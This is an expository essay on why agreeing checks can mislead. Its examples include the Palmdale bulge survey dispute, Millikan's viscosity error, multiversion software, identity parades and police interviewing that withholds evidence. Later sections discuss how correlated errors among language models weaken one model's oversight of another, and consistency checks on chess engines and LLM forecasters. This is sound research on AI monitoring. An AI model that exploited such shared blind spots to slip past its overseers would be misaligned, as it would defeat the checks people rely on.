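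Lydia McGrew suggests asking whether the evidence jointly supports some hypothesis, rather than measuring how well the contents of reports fit together. The hypothesis may go beyond anything the reports state. If John was at the scene of the robbery, owned the right gun and deposited a large sum the next day, she would ask how much these facts together raise the probability that he was the robber. This is close to using Bayes' theorem to test a single claim against other facts.

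### What disagreement proves

If a crime had only one culprit, and one witness names Smith while another names Jones, the witnesses can't both be right. This is true however reliable they are and whether or not they have talked to each other, so we can conclude it without estimating any probabilities. Agreement between witnesses never gives this kind of certainty, because its weight as evidence depends on how reliable and how independent they are.

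A contradiction proves only that there is an error somewhere. With the weak witnesses from the earlier example, the chance that at least one would be wrong was already 92 per cent, so the contradiction adds little information. If each had been right 95 per cent of the time, that chance would have been about 10 per cent, and the contradiction would reveal an error that people probably didn't expect.

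Reliability also determines how much a disagreement lowers the probability of a claim. Suppose a weak witness has raised the probability of Smith's guilt to 28 per cent. If another weak witness names Jones, the probability falls only to 23 per cent. If the second witness is right 95 per cent of the time, it falls to 2 per cent. A verified claim affects a claim it contradicts in the same way as this more reliable witness.

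Olsson concludes that coherence matters mainly because incoherence among our beliefs is often a good reason to consider revising them, even if coherence is a poor reason to think them true. According to Huemer's (2006) review of Olsson's book *Against Coherence*, its main findings are that high coherence cannot ensure a high probability of truth and that greater coherence does not generally imply a higher probability of truth.

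Neither finding affects the use of contradictions to detect errors, because detection relies on logic and on the truth of the constraint. But the proof about worthless witnesses shows why the checking argument needs verified claims. If no claim in a network had any support of its own, removing the contradictions would leave a consistent set that nobody had reason to believe. The impossibility theorems don't undermine the checking argument, because it doesn't need to rank whole networks by their coherence. They do undermine the further claim that one body of claims must be closer to the truth than another because its parts fit together better.

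The proof and the theorems also assume independence, which an investigator often has to establish, and a minor contradiction can sometimes help to do so. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the second witness against Smith has memorised the first one's story. Two honest witnesses would disagree about the colour of the getaway car 40 per cent of the time, whether Smith is guilty or not, but a witness who had memorised the story never would. If their accounts match in every detail, the probability that Smith is guilty is only about 30 per cent. If they disagree about the car's colour, one of them must be wrong, but the second witness can't have memorised the story, and the probability that Smith is guilty is 58 per cent.

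## When the checks share their errors

A detail such as the colour of a getaway car can show that one witness didn't memorise another's story, but most shared errors can't be detected this way. Two formulas show roughly how much such errors weaken a set of checks.

The first is for measurements. Suppose *n* measurements are equally precise, each with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*. With independent errors it would be σ²/*n*, so the *n* measurements are worth only as much as

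*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten measurements with ρ = 0.5 count as 1.8, and no number of them counts as more than 2.

| Correlation ρ | Ten measurements count as | A hundred count as | Upper limit (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Such a correlation can arise when each error has a part common to all the measurements and a separate part of its own. Then ρ is the common part's share of the variance. Averaging shrinks the separate parts but not the common part. The scatter of the measurements around their average depends only on the separate parts, so measurements with a large common error can agree closely.

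For checks that either catch a false claim or miss it, suppose that a share *c* of errors escapes all the checks together, and that the rest escape each check independently with probability *m*. The chance that *n* checks all miss an error is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*^*n*.

With *c* = 5 per cent, *m* = 0.5 and *n* = 10, this is 5.1 per cent. Someone who assumed independence would expect 0.1 per cent. Ten more checks of the same kind would lower the figure only to 5.0, while halving *c* would lower it to 2.6.

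### The Palmdale bulge

In *Aseismic uplift in southern California* (1976), Robert Castle and two colleagues at the US Geological Survey reported that at least 12,000 square kilometres of southern California had risen 15 to 25 centimetres since about 1960. In *The Evolution of the Southern California Uplift, 1955 Through 1976* (1984), Castle, Elliot and colleagues put the area at more than 60,000 square kilometres, at least half of which had risen 30 to 35 centimetres by 1974. The uplift became known as the Palmdale bulge, after a town on the San Andreas Fault. Kerr (1981) recalls in *Science* that geophysicists immediately had to consider whether a great earthquake was imminent.

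The evidence came from repeated levelling. A surveyor stands midway between two upright rods about 60 metres apart, reads the scale on each through a horizontal telescope, and subtracts the readings to get the difference in height. The team then moves the rear rod ahead of the other and repeats this, perhaps a thousand times in 50 kilometres. If a later survey of the same route finds a greater climb, the land at the top may have risen. Castle and colleagues estimated that the difference between two good surveys over 300 kilometres would have a standard deviation of about 24 millimetres due to random errors. A rise of 30 centimetres is more than twelve times that.

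But suppose the marks on the rods are slightly too close together, so that every reading is too large by 1 part in 10,000. A team climbs 1,000 metres to a pass, descends 400 to a valley, and descends another 600 to where it began. It records 1,000.10 metres up, then 400.04 and 600.06 down. The recorded height of the pass is 10 centimetres too high, yet the loop closes exactly: 1,000.10 − 400.04 − 600.06 = 0. Every other loop measured with those rods closes too, because multiplying all the height differences by the same number leaves a sum of zero at zero. The error is therefore undetectable, however many loops the network has. If the earlier survey used accurate rods, the pass will seem to have risen by 10 centimetres.

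If the team had changed rods at the pass, climbing with the faulty pair and descending with an accurate one, the loop would have failed to close, with a gap of 10 centimetres.

Warm air near the ground can have a similar effect. It bends light, and on a slope it bends the uphill sighting more than the downhill one, so the measured climb comes out too small. The measured descent on the other side is also too small, so much of the error can cancel round a loop. The error in a sighting grows with the square of its length. According to *Saugus-Palmdale, California, field test for refraction error in historical leveling surveys* (Stein, Whalen and colleagues, 1986), surveyors on a route into Palmdale shortened their sightings from 60 metres to 26 between 1955 and 1971. Under the same conditions, that would have removed about four fifths of the error. Mountains that earlier surveys had measured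 as too low would then have seemed to rise, because the later surveys were more accurate.

David Jackson, a geophysicist in Los Angeles, began to question the bulge in 1979. He found that the rods used in a 1964 survey from San Pedro to Palmdale had an error of about 100 parts per million, or 1 in 10,000, as in the example. In *Mountain or No Hill?*, a Los Angeles Times article, he complained that some rods had gone 18 years without calibration. Kerr reports that Jackson first thought the 1964 error typical but later considered it extreme, while two other researchers found that most rod errors were nearer 30 parts per million. That would account for only 3 centimetres per kilometre of climb. William Strange of the National Geodetic Survey thought refraction, the bending of light, mattered more. After he made an approximate correction for it, 5 to 10 centimetres of uplift remained.

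Castle's group had considered these possibilities. They stated plainly that loop closures cannot reveal errors that depend on height, and they looked for other evidence:

- If rod error had produced the uplift, the apparent rise should have followed the height of the terrain almost perfectly, and in general it didn't.
- Surveys over different routes gave closely matching heights for Palmdale, both before and after the uplift.
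- The rise appeared on five separate lines within about two years, which they thought errors could hardly have produced by chance.
- Surveys from before and after a change in the rules that halved the longest permitted sighting had agreed with each other, and the uplift came later.

The agreement between routes is also central to *An assessment of the accuracy of the geodetic measurements* (1981), another USGS reply. It is weaker evidence against rod errors than it looks, because every route between two towns has the same net climb, so rods with the same scale error would give matching heights on all of them. It is stronger evidence against refraction errors, which vary with the slope, the ground and the weather. The argument from five lines assumes that their errors would be independent, but a change in surveying practice could affect many lines at once. The argument from the change in the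 rules is harder to answer, but it is less decisive if the sightings that surveyors actually used kept getting shorter until 1971, as Stein and colleagues found on the Palmdale route.

In May and June 1981 the two sides' agencies tested refraction on the 50-kilometre route from Saugus to Palmdale. A team levelled the route with long and short sightings (averaging 42 and 22 metres) and recorded the air temperature at three heights. Whalen and Strange (1983), in *The 1981 Saugus to Palmdale, California, Leveling Refraction Test*, report that the short sightings gave the larger height difference in 47 of 60 sections. At Palmdale the two surveys differed by 51 millimetres. A standard formula applied to the recorded temperatures gave an error of 82 millimetres for the long sightings and 27 for the short ones, which predicts a difference of 55 millimetres, very close to the measured 51.

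Castle objected that light winds had made the conditions nearly ideal for refraction. He suspected that 26 millimetres of the gap, for which he used a preliminary figure of 40, came from an unknown error that depended on the direction of sighting. Castle, Brown and colleagues (1983), in *An examination of the southern California field test*, then showed that the gap almost vanished if they dropped the sections, fewer than a third, that fell below a certain surveying standard. How much this proves depends on why those sections fell short. If they fell short because the two surveys disagreed there, dropping them would also have removed any refraction error.

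Craymer and Vaníček (1989), in *Comment on "Saugus-Palmdale, California, Field Test for Refraction Error"*, found evidence for both sides. Their analysis of the test showed a clear refraction effect, but also signs that the rods had been sinking slightly into the ground, and an error that grew with the height difference. They had blamed that error on the rods' scales, but withdrew the explanation when they learned more about how the team had run the test, and had no other.

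Stein and colleagues corrected six old surveys of the route for refraction, rod errors and sinking ground. They found that Palmdale had risen 56 ± 16 millimetres relative to Saugus between 1955 and 1965, about a third of the earlier figure, so the ground probably did move. In 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times article *I think most scientists in the field would like to know*, Castle was still sure that the bulge had existed, but Jackson was still not sure.

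### The charge of the electron

Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge also depended on the viscosity of air, its resistance to flow, which repeating the experiment could not check. He timed tiny drops of oil as they fell through air and as an electric field pulled them up again. He needed the viscosity twice to calculate a drop's charge. The drop's radius, calculated from the speed of its fall, is proportional to the square root of the viscosity, and the drag that the electric force must overcome is proportional to the viscosity times the radius. The charge therefore varies as the viscosity to the power 3/2, so an error of 0.5 per cent in the viscosity becomes an error of 0.75 per cent in the charge.

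Millikan (1913), in *On the Elementary Electrical Charge and the Avogadro Constant*, observes that his earlier values agreed so well that any appreciable error had to be in the constants they shared. He had two colleagues remeasure one of these, the viscosity of air, by different methods, neither knowing the other's result. He combined their values with the best he could find from three other methods, and all five lay within 1 part in 1,000 of their mean. He concluded that the remaining uncertainty was smaller than that.

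It was probably about four times larger. Millikan's value for the electron's charge was 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, about 0.6 per cent below the modern value of 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹. The American Institute of Physics attributes most of the difference to his "plausible but wrong value for the viscosity of air". If viscosity explains all of the difference, his viscosity figure was about 0.4 per cent too low.

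Millikan chose which determination would represent each method, which may partly explain how five methods agreed on a wrong number. He also excluded several German results, about 1.3 per cent above his mean, because the experimenters had used very narrow tubes. His reasons were good, and those results were probably further from the truth than his own. But they were too high, and without them his table contained no sign that his mean might be too low.

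Physicists used X-rays to find the electron's charge by a method that didn't involve air. They measured an X-ray's wavelength with a finely ruled grating, then used the X-ray to measure the spacing of atoms in a crystal. From the spacing, they calculated the number of atoms in a mole, a standard amount of a substance. They divided the electric charge carried by a mole of singly charged atoms by that number to get the charge of one electron. *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) lists published X-ray results of 1.603 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs in 1931 and between 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ and 1.603 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs in 1935. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) notes that later values lie outside Millikan's stated uncertainty.

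The physicist Richard Feynman explained these years differently. He said the published values crept upwards because people looked harder for mistakes when their result was far above Millikan's than when it was close. Experimenters who do this share an error even if their apparatus has nothing in common. The compilation gives his explanation only modest support. Apart from a review of existing results, just two values from other methods seem tied to Millikan's, and one of those has an uncertainty wide enough to include the modern figure.

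### Programs written separately

One way engineers have tried to create independent checks is to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions, and accept the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, they will rarely fail together.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million further tests. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

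Yet two or more versions failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened fewer than 130 times. In two tests, eight versions failed at once. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later studied the faults and found that some programmers had made equivalent mistakes, while others had made different mistakes that happened to affect the same inputs. Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of the method, objected that the experiment had not followed the development rules he recommended. Stricter rules might well reduce the number of shared failures, but engineers still can't assume that versions will fail independently.

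Programmers don't need to copy one another, or even to make the same mistake, for this to happen. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown in 1985 that it is enough for some inputs to be harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. Two versions written separately both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

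(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on a random half of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails 0.5 per cent of the time. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 1 input in 40,000, but they actually fail together on 1 in 400. Similarly, proofreaders or auditors who have never met may still overlook the same well-hidden errors.

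### Too much agreement

When checks might share a fault, extra agreement can lower confidence. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) prove this in *Too good to be true*, using an identity parade as one example. The numbers below are invented to illustrate their reasoning.

Suppose a suspect has a 50 per cent chance of being guilty. In a fair identity parade, each witness independently has a 50 per cent chance of picking him if he is guilty and a 10 per cent chance if he is innocent. There is also a 1 per cent chance that the parade is biased, perhaps because he is the only man in it with a beard. In that case, each witness has a 90 per cent chance of picking him whether he is guilty or not.

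| Witnesses, all of whom pick the suspect | Probability that he is guilty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 5 | 86% |
| 10 | 56% |
| 20 | 50% |

Witnesses in a fair parade often fail to recognise a guilty man, so all ten would identify him only about once in a thousand parades. In a biased parade, all ten would pick him about one time in three. After ten identifications, bias is therefore the better explanation, even though it was very unlikely at the start, and a biased parade reveals nothing about guilt. If only five of the ten had picked him, the probability of guilt would be over 99 per cent.

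The probability of guilt falls here because honest witnesses make many mistakes and biased ones agree more often than honest ones do. If honest witnesses always recognised a guilty man, each further identification would raise that probability. Unanimity is therefore not suspicious in general, as when ten people agree that a shop was open.

Gunn and colleagues also apply the argument to a test that cryptographers use to find prime numbers. A computer fault can spoil every repetition of the test, so repeating it many times doesn't make the chance of a mistake as small as it seems. Allowing for such faults raises the error rate by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰ over some published estimates.

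### Language models that make the same mistakes

People now often ask one language model to check another's answer. The check adds less when the two models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and on screening job applications. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong options.

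Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge tends to favour models similar to itself. Both studies predate the current models, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

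A simple calculation illustrates how much such overlap can weaken a check. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly, and someone trusts an answer only when both give it. If the models err independently and pick at random among three wrong options, about 2 per cent of the trusted answers will be wrong. If they pick the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time when both are wrong, the figure rises to 3.6 per cent. If they also tend to err on the same questions, so that both are wrong on 12 per cent of questions instead of 4, it rises to 9 per cent.

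### Testing for independence and increasing it

The most direct test is to plant errors and count how many the checks miss. If two independent checks each miss 10 per cent of the planted errors, about 1 per cent should get past both. Suppose 6 per cent do. The common-fault formula then gives a *c* of almost 6 per cent, and adding more checks of that kind can't reduce the share missed below *c*. The estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones, which may be harder to spot.

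When nobody knows the right answers, people can swap parts between checks and see whether the discrepancy moves with them. Craymer, Vaníček and Castle (1995), in *Estimation of rod scale errors in geodetic leveling*, recommend using each pair of rods in several surveys, preferably in regions where the ground moves differently. A discrepancy that follows the rods from one region to another suggests a scale error rather than uplift. In 55 surveys of southern California, they found eight apparent scale errors among 37 pairs of rods. Only one was larger than the uncertainty they expected in its calibration, and they advised caution about all eight because other checks gave different answers.

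Researchers can also vary the suspected cause deliberately, as the 1981 test did with the length of the sightings. Keeping people ignorant of one another's results, as Millikan did with his two colleagues, prevents them from adjusting their work until the results agree, but it doesn't protect them from a fault that affects both methods.

Adding a different kind of check usually helps more than adding another of the same kind. In the earlier example, ten checks with one common fault missed 5.1 per cent of errors. Suppose there are instead five checks of one kind and five of another, and each kind has its own, unrelated blind spot of 5 per cent of errors. Each group alone misses 8 per cent, but together they miss only 0.6 per cent. The gain is smaller if the blind spots overlap, and it can be larger than independence would give if the two kinds are chosen so that errors hard for one to detect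 are easy for the other. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller proved this last result for computer programs in 1989.

It can be hard to predict which differences between checks will matter. Surveyors levelled about 25,000 kilometres in the United States between 1972 and 1980 with the Ni 1, an instrument that the Earth's magnetic field deflected slightly. According to the USGS, the error was largest on lines running towards magnetic north and could reach 15 centimetres in about 100 kilometres. New rods and shorter sightings would not have removed it. Closing the loops would have revealed little of it, because a team that returns to its starting point has gone as far south as north, so the error largely cancels. Levelling the same line with an instrument that magnetism didn't affect would have exposed it.

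## Sets of falsehoods that agree with one another

False claims can agree by accident, as when a badly marked measuring rod gives hundreds of false heights that are consistent with one another. A liar can also make false claims agree deliberately, and if he does it well, comparing them with one another won't expose them. The argument about an isolated falsehood doesn't apply in that case, because the neighbours of each false claim are false too.

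Bertrand Russell argued against the coherence theory of truth by pointing out that falsehoods can agree with one another. According to an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, his target was the Oxford philosopher H. H. Joachim, who held that real truth belongs only to a complete system of interlocking beliefs. Russell objected that "Bishop Stubbs died on the gallows" might be part of a coherent story of the bishop's life. In fact William Stubbs, the Bishop of Oxford, died in his bed in 1901.

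Anyone who wants to fit the hanging into history has to change other claims as well, so that Stubbs committed a crime and stood trial, and everyone who reported a peaceful death was mistaken or lying. Once enough claims have changed, no contradiction is left. The *alternative-systems objection* is that coherence can't identify the truth, because incompatible systems of claims can be equally coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that preferring the largest or simplest system doesn't help, since two systems may be equally large and equally simple.

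The essay replies that a coherent system needs controls on what people may add to it. People who accepted whatever they liked could also believe that Stubbs drowned at sea or ate too many bananas, and their beliefs would soon contradict one another. In the checking argument, verification provides the control. If people saw Stubbs die in his bed, a storyteller can't change what they saw, though he can ignore them or call them liars.

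This reply only partly succeeds, because verified claims rule out only the false stories that contradict them. In the earlier example of six reports on four politicians' parties, a journalist who puts Dora in the wrong party gets three reports wrong, yet the six reports don't contradict one another. Checking any one of those three exposes the error, but someone who verifies only the other three learns nothing about Dora, even though half of all the reports are now verified.

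Coherence theorists say that the relevant system is the one people believe, but the philosopher Ralph Walker objected in 1989 that an invented system can include the claim that people believe it. A liar can also invent verification, such as a doctor who confirmed how Stubbs died, so a claim is verified only if somebody really tested it.

### What a consistent lie costs

Hartwig (2005) explains in *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, a doctoral thesis in psychology, that a liar's story has to agree with the facts the listener knows, contain enough detail to sound like real experience, and be simple enough to repeat later. Extra detail makes the story more convincing, but it also gives the listener more to check and the liar more to remember.

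Each invented claim also brings its own constraints. The man who invented a business trip soon had to invent a client and an absent boss. He can stop when he reaches a claim that nobody can check, such as what he was thinking on the train, or one he controls, such as an entry in his own diary. Relying on a friend to lie for him is less secure, because someone can question the friend separately.

A simple model shows how much these stopping points matter. Suppose each checkable false claim obliges the liar to falsify three more. If 80 per cent of those are stopping points, each checkable false claim leads on average to 0.6 other checkable ones, and the lie contains an average of 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 checkable falsehoods, including the original. At 70 per cent, the average is 10. At two thirds or below, there is no finite average, and the liar may never be able to stop.

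A lie with more checkable falsehoods is more likely to contradict a verified claim. If people have verified a random tenth of the checkable claims, a lie with 10 checkable falsehoods contradicts none of the verified ones with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. With 20, the chance is 12 per cent.

Experiments suggest that liars try to say little that can be checked. A suspect who says she was alone in her kitchen gives the police less to check than one who says she was on the number 25 bus. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) describes a meta-analysis that pooled 28 comparisons between liars and truth-tellers from earlier studies. Liars gave fewer checkable details, by about half a standard deviation, but no more uncheckable ones. Most of the studies were too small to be reliable, and the researchers who proposed the idea had co-written many of those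 with the largest effects.

### Lying about laws and about evidence

A liar can deny the constraints that connect facts instead of lying about more facts. In *Dark Side Epistemology*, Yudkowsky describes how someone who starts by lying about particular facts may go on to lie about general laws, and then about the rules of reasoning.

His main example is the creationist who claims that someone designed the human body. Denying the theory of evolution is less work than misdescribing each part of the body, because it removes many conflicts with the design claim at once. But biologists have strong evidence for the theory, so the creationist may next misrepresent what scientists mean by "theory", or treat a scientist's admission that she isn't absolutely certain as a concession.

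Yudkowsky also imagines a man who believes there is a dragon in his garage. When someone asks for evidence, he replies that beliefs about dragons don't require any. The other person explains that a map drawn without looking at the streets will almost certainly be wrong. The man answers that "almost certainly" still leaves a chance. He has moved from defending a claim about his garage to rejecting the reasons for looking inside it.

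A liar who denies a general law takes a risk, because the law is strongly constrained and anyone who knows the subject can test it. He is safer denying that beliefs need evidence, since no fact can then count against him, but he also has no grounds to object when a neighbour claims that the garage contains a unicorn instead.

Yudkowsky suspects that some popular sayings, such as "Everyone has a right to their own opinion", began as defences of this kind, but he offers no history of the saying to support this. He warns that blaming an idea on its inventor's bad intentions doesn't refute it, and he thinks most people who repeat such sayings are deceived rather than dishonest.

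### Listeners who do not follow the links

Most liars don't need to build a consistent set of falsehoods, because few listeners have the time or memory to follow a claim's consequences. Someone who hears that snake oil cures depression won't compare this with everything he knows about depression. He may overlook a small inconsistency, and where his own ideas are vague, the claim won't contradict them.

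In the model, if every claim can be checked but the listener follows each link only one time in four, each false claim leads to 0.75 others on average, so the liar needs only four claims in total. If the listener followed every link, the liar would have to keep adding claims.

This is a serious objection to the idea that lies fail on their own. A lie usually fails because someone has a reason to investigate it, and the liar may have prepared for someone else.

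### Interviewers who hold back what they know

A police interviewer can choose which links to follow and can conceal which facts the police have verified. Hartwig first measured how well officers detect lies when they question suspects in their own way. Thirty officers, who averaged almost 22 years' service, each interviewed a student who either had or hadn't taken part in a mock drug deal. Their judgements of who was lying were not significantly better than chance.

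Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting Deception Via Strategic Disclosure of Evidence*, varied when the interviewer revealed the evidence to 58 mock suspects. The guilty ones had stolen money from a briefcase in a shop, while the innocent ones had touched the briefcase there during a harmless task. The interviewer could truthfully tell either group that witnesses had seen them in the shop and that their fingerprints were on the briefcase, so the evidence alone couldn't show who was guilty.

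Each suspect gave a free account and then answered specific questions, such as whether they had been in the shop or touched the briefcase. The researchers measured how often suspects mentioned the facts in the evidence in their free accounts and how often they contradicted those facts in their answers. When the interviewer revealed the evidence at the start, guilty and innocent suspects did not differ on either measure. When the interviewer revealed it at the end, guilty suspects mentioned fewer of the facts and contradicted more of them than innocent ones did. Another 116 people watched the recorded interviews and judged whether each suspect was lying.

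In another experiment, Hartwig and her colleagues had 82 police trainees interview one mock suspect each. Half the trainees first took a course of about three hours in the *strategic use of evidence*, where they learned to ask about facts in the evidence without revealing that they knew them. For instance, if a witness had seen the suspect's car near the crime, the trainee would ask whether the suspect had a car, what it looked like, and where he had driven it that day.

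| Who judged | When the suspect learned of the evidence | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced officers | Officer's choice | 56.7% |
| People watching recordings | At the start | 42.9% |
| People watching recordings | At the end | 61.7% |
| Untrained police trainees | Trainee's choice | 56.1% |
| Trained police trainees | At the end, after questions about it | 85.4% |

The people watching late-disclosure recordings recognised about two thirds of the lies but only slightly more than half of the truthful statements. Hartwig suggests they took contradicting the evidence as a sign of lying but did not take agreeing with it as a sign of honesty. The trainees who had received training recognised both equally well. Liars, but not truth-tellers, contradicted the evidence more often when a trained interviewer questioned them.

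Even at the best accuracy rate, many of the suspects judged to be lying would be telling the truth if few suspects lied. Trainees who had received the training judged 86 per cent of liars and 15 per cent of truth-tellers to be lying. At those rates, if one suspect in ten lied, only about 39 per cent of those judged to be lying would be liars. The mock crime was also simple, the suspects were students, and nobody tested whether the effect of the training lasted.

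Later studies mostly confirm that the timing matters. In *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021), Oleszkiewicz and Watson found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often than innocent ones, and that guilty suspects did so more often when interviewers revealed it late or gradually than when they revealed it early. They urge considerable caution about the size of some effects, because there were signs that smaller studies tended to report larger differences.

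Innocent suspects sometimes contradict the evidence too, so Brennen and Magnussen treat a contradiction as a reason to investigate further rather than as proof of guilt. The evidence may also be wrong. *When the Evidence Is Incorrect* points out that these interviewing methods assume the evidence is correct, which researchers can guarantee in an experiment but police often can't.

People who accept a false claim may use it to reject a true one, as a case described in *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* (Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2016) shows. In 2000, police in New Baltimore, Michigan, arrested three teenagers for the murder of a pizza-shop worker. Two of them confessed, then withdrew their confessions and said the police had coerced them. Several people said that all three had been at a party miles away, but because of the confessions nobody took this seriously. The two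 spent over six months in prison before the real killer confessed.

### Fitting a story to the evidence

The experiments show why a liar's knowledge of which facts have been verified matters more than the number of those facts. A suspect who learns at the start that his fingerprints are on the briefcase can still deny the theft and say that he moved the briefcase to reach something behind it. His story then agrees with every fact the interviewer has.

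The earlier calculation assumed that the liar didn't know which tenth of the checkable claims people had verified. A lie with 20 checkable falsehoods then had a 12 per cent chance of contradicting none of the verified claims. If the liar knows half of the verified claims and avoids contradicting them, the chance rises to 34 per cent. If he knows nine tenths of them, it rises to 80 per cent, and if he knows them all, he can avoid contradicting any.

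Liars also adjust their stories during an interview. *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool* gives the example of a suspect who begins to realise that a camera filmed him in a shopping centre where a robbery took place. He then admits that he was in the centre but still denies entering the shop. His new story fits the film but contradicts what he told the interviewer earlier. This is one advantage of revealing evidence gradually. Investigators can gain a similar advantage by verifying new facts after the suspect has committed to a story.

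### Consistency as a sign of honesty

Many people think a consistent story is probably true, even when they have no outside evidence to compare it with. *The inconsistent suspect*, by Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag, reviews research on this kind of consistency and three others. A newer set of meta-analyses, *What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, covers the same four kinds, using 52 studies with about 4,370 participants. The table gives the average difference in consistency between liars and truth-tellers, in standard deviations. The last column gives this as the chance that a randomly chosen liar is less consistent than a randomly chosen truth-teller, assuming both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

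| Comparison | Difference | Chance that the liar is less consistent |
|---|---|---|
| A statement with the evidence | 1.38 | 84% |
| Statements by different members of a group | 0.39 (not significant) | 61% |
| Parts of one statement | 0.22 | 56% |
| One person's statements on different occasions | 0.05 (not significant) | 51% |

A story's internal consistency is nearly useless as a sign of honesty. For statements made on different occasions, the results were almost ten times as probable under the hypothesis that liars and truth-tellers are equally consistent as under the hypothesis that they differ. Within single statements, the two groups differed slightly, mainly in outright contradictions, which were rare.

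*Come lie with me*, a thesis on deception by groups, concludes that honest and lying pairs may or may not differ, depending on how noticeable the details are and how researchers define consistency. In one of its studies, people distrusted statements that contradicted each other, but not statements that merely had little in common.

Masip and colleagues discuss a likely reason why liars stay so consistent across repeated interviews. A liar tries to repeat what he said last time, while a truth-teller tries to remember the event again. Because memory is partly reconstruction, the truth-teller's second account differs from the first.

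These differences are often harmless. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* reports an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher in which people recalled an event twice. Details that appeared in both accounts were right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for details left out of the second account and 87 per cent for details added to it. An interviewer who distrusted every change would therefore reject much true information. Only contradictory details were unreliable, at 49 per cent. If both versions count, that figure can't exceed 50 per cent, because two contradictory answers can't both be right.

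Masip and colleagues looked for questions that would stop liars from just repeating themselves. Innocent participants did several tasks, while guilty ones committed a mock crime and then had to claim to have done the tasks. Before the interview, the guilty could ask the experimenter anything about the tasks. The interviewer asked for quick answers to specific questions, some about details as minor as the colour of an office door. A week later, without warning, the interviewer asked the same questions again.

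This time the liars were less consistent than the truth-tellers. Consistency alone classified about 70 per cent of participants correctly, and a measure that also included evasive answers classified over 90 per cent correctly. The interviewers were right only 54 per cent of the time. But the method relies partly on surprise, and a liar who expected a second interview could write down his answers after the first.

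## Consistency checks on language models

Asking related questions is also one of the few ways to test a computer model when nobody knows the right answers. A chess program may play better than anyone who could judge its moves, and nobody can check a forecast about 2028 yet. An examiner can still check whether the model's answers contradict each other. But all the answers come from the same model, and none of them is a verified claim.

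*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a general method in which an examiner asks a model questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then checks whether the model's answers are related in that way too. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning must give it at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. If the answers break the rule, at least one is wrong, but the examiner can't tell which.

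Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human. It rates each position from −1 for an expected loss to 1 for an expected win. If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, turning or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.1 in 6.1 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5, half the distance between a draw and a win, in 0.09 per cent, or about 180 positions. A search for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

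The wrong ratings conflict with other ratings, and a computer can find the conflicts with little computation. Identifying which rating is wrong usually requires other evidence. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move its estimate fell to zero, because White now had a chance to checkmate. A person can verify a checkmate, so the first estimate was clearly wrong. If Leela misjudged a position by the same amount in every orientation, the symmetry check would not detect the error.

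Language models broke simpler rules. GPT-4's forecasts of sporting records sometimes got worse from one year to the next, although a record can't get worse. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes became more likely to grant a defendant bail when the researchers added crimes to his criminal record. The rule about bail is less certain than the others because it concerns how judges ought to decide.

### Forecasts that a bettor could exploit

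*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the work on forecasts to ten rules of probability and compared violations of those rules with later accuracy.

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 to an event happening and 0.5 to it not happening. The two can't both be right, because they add up to 1.1 instead of 1. If the forecaster will buy bets at prices that match these probabilities, a bettor can sell it two tickets. One costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the event happens, and the other costs 50 cents and pays $1 if it doesn't. The bettor collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens.

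Paleka and colleagues score a violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee in a market where each trade moves the price. For a probability *p* of the event and *q* of its negation, the score is

−2 ln[√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)].

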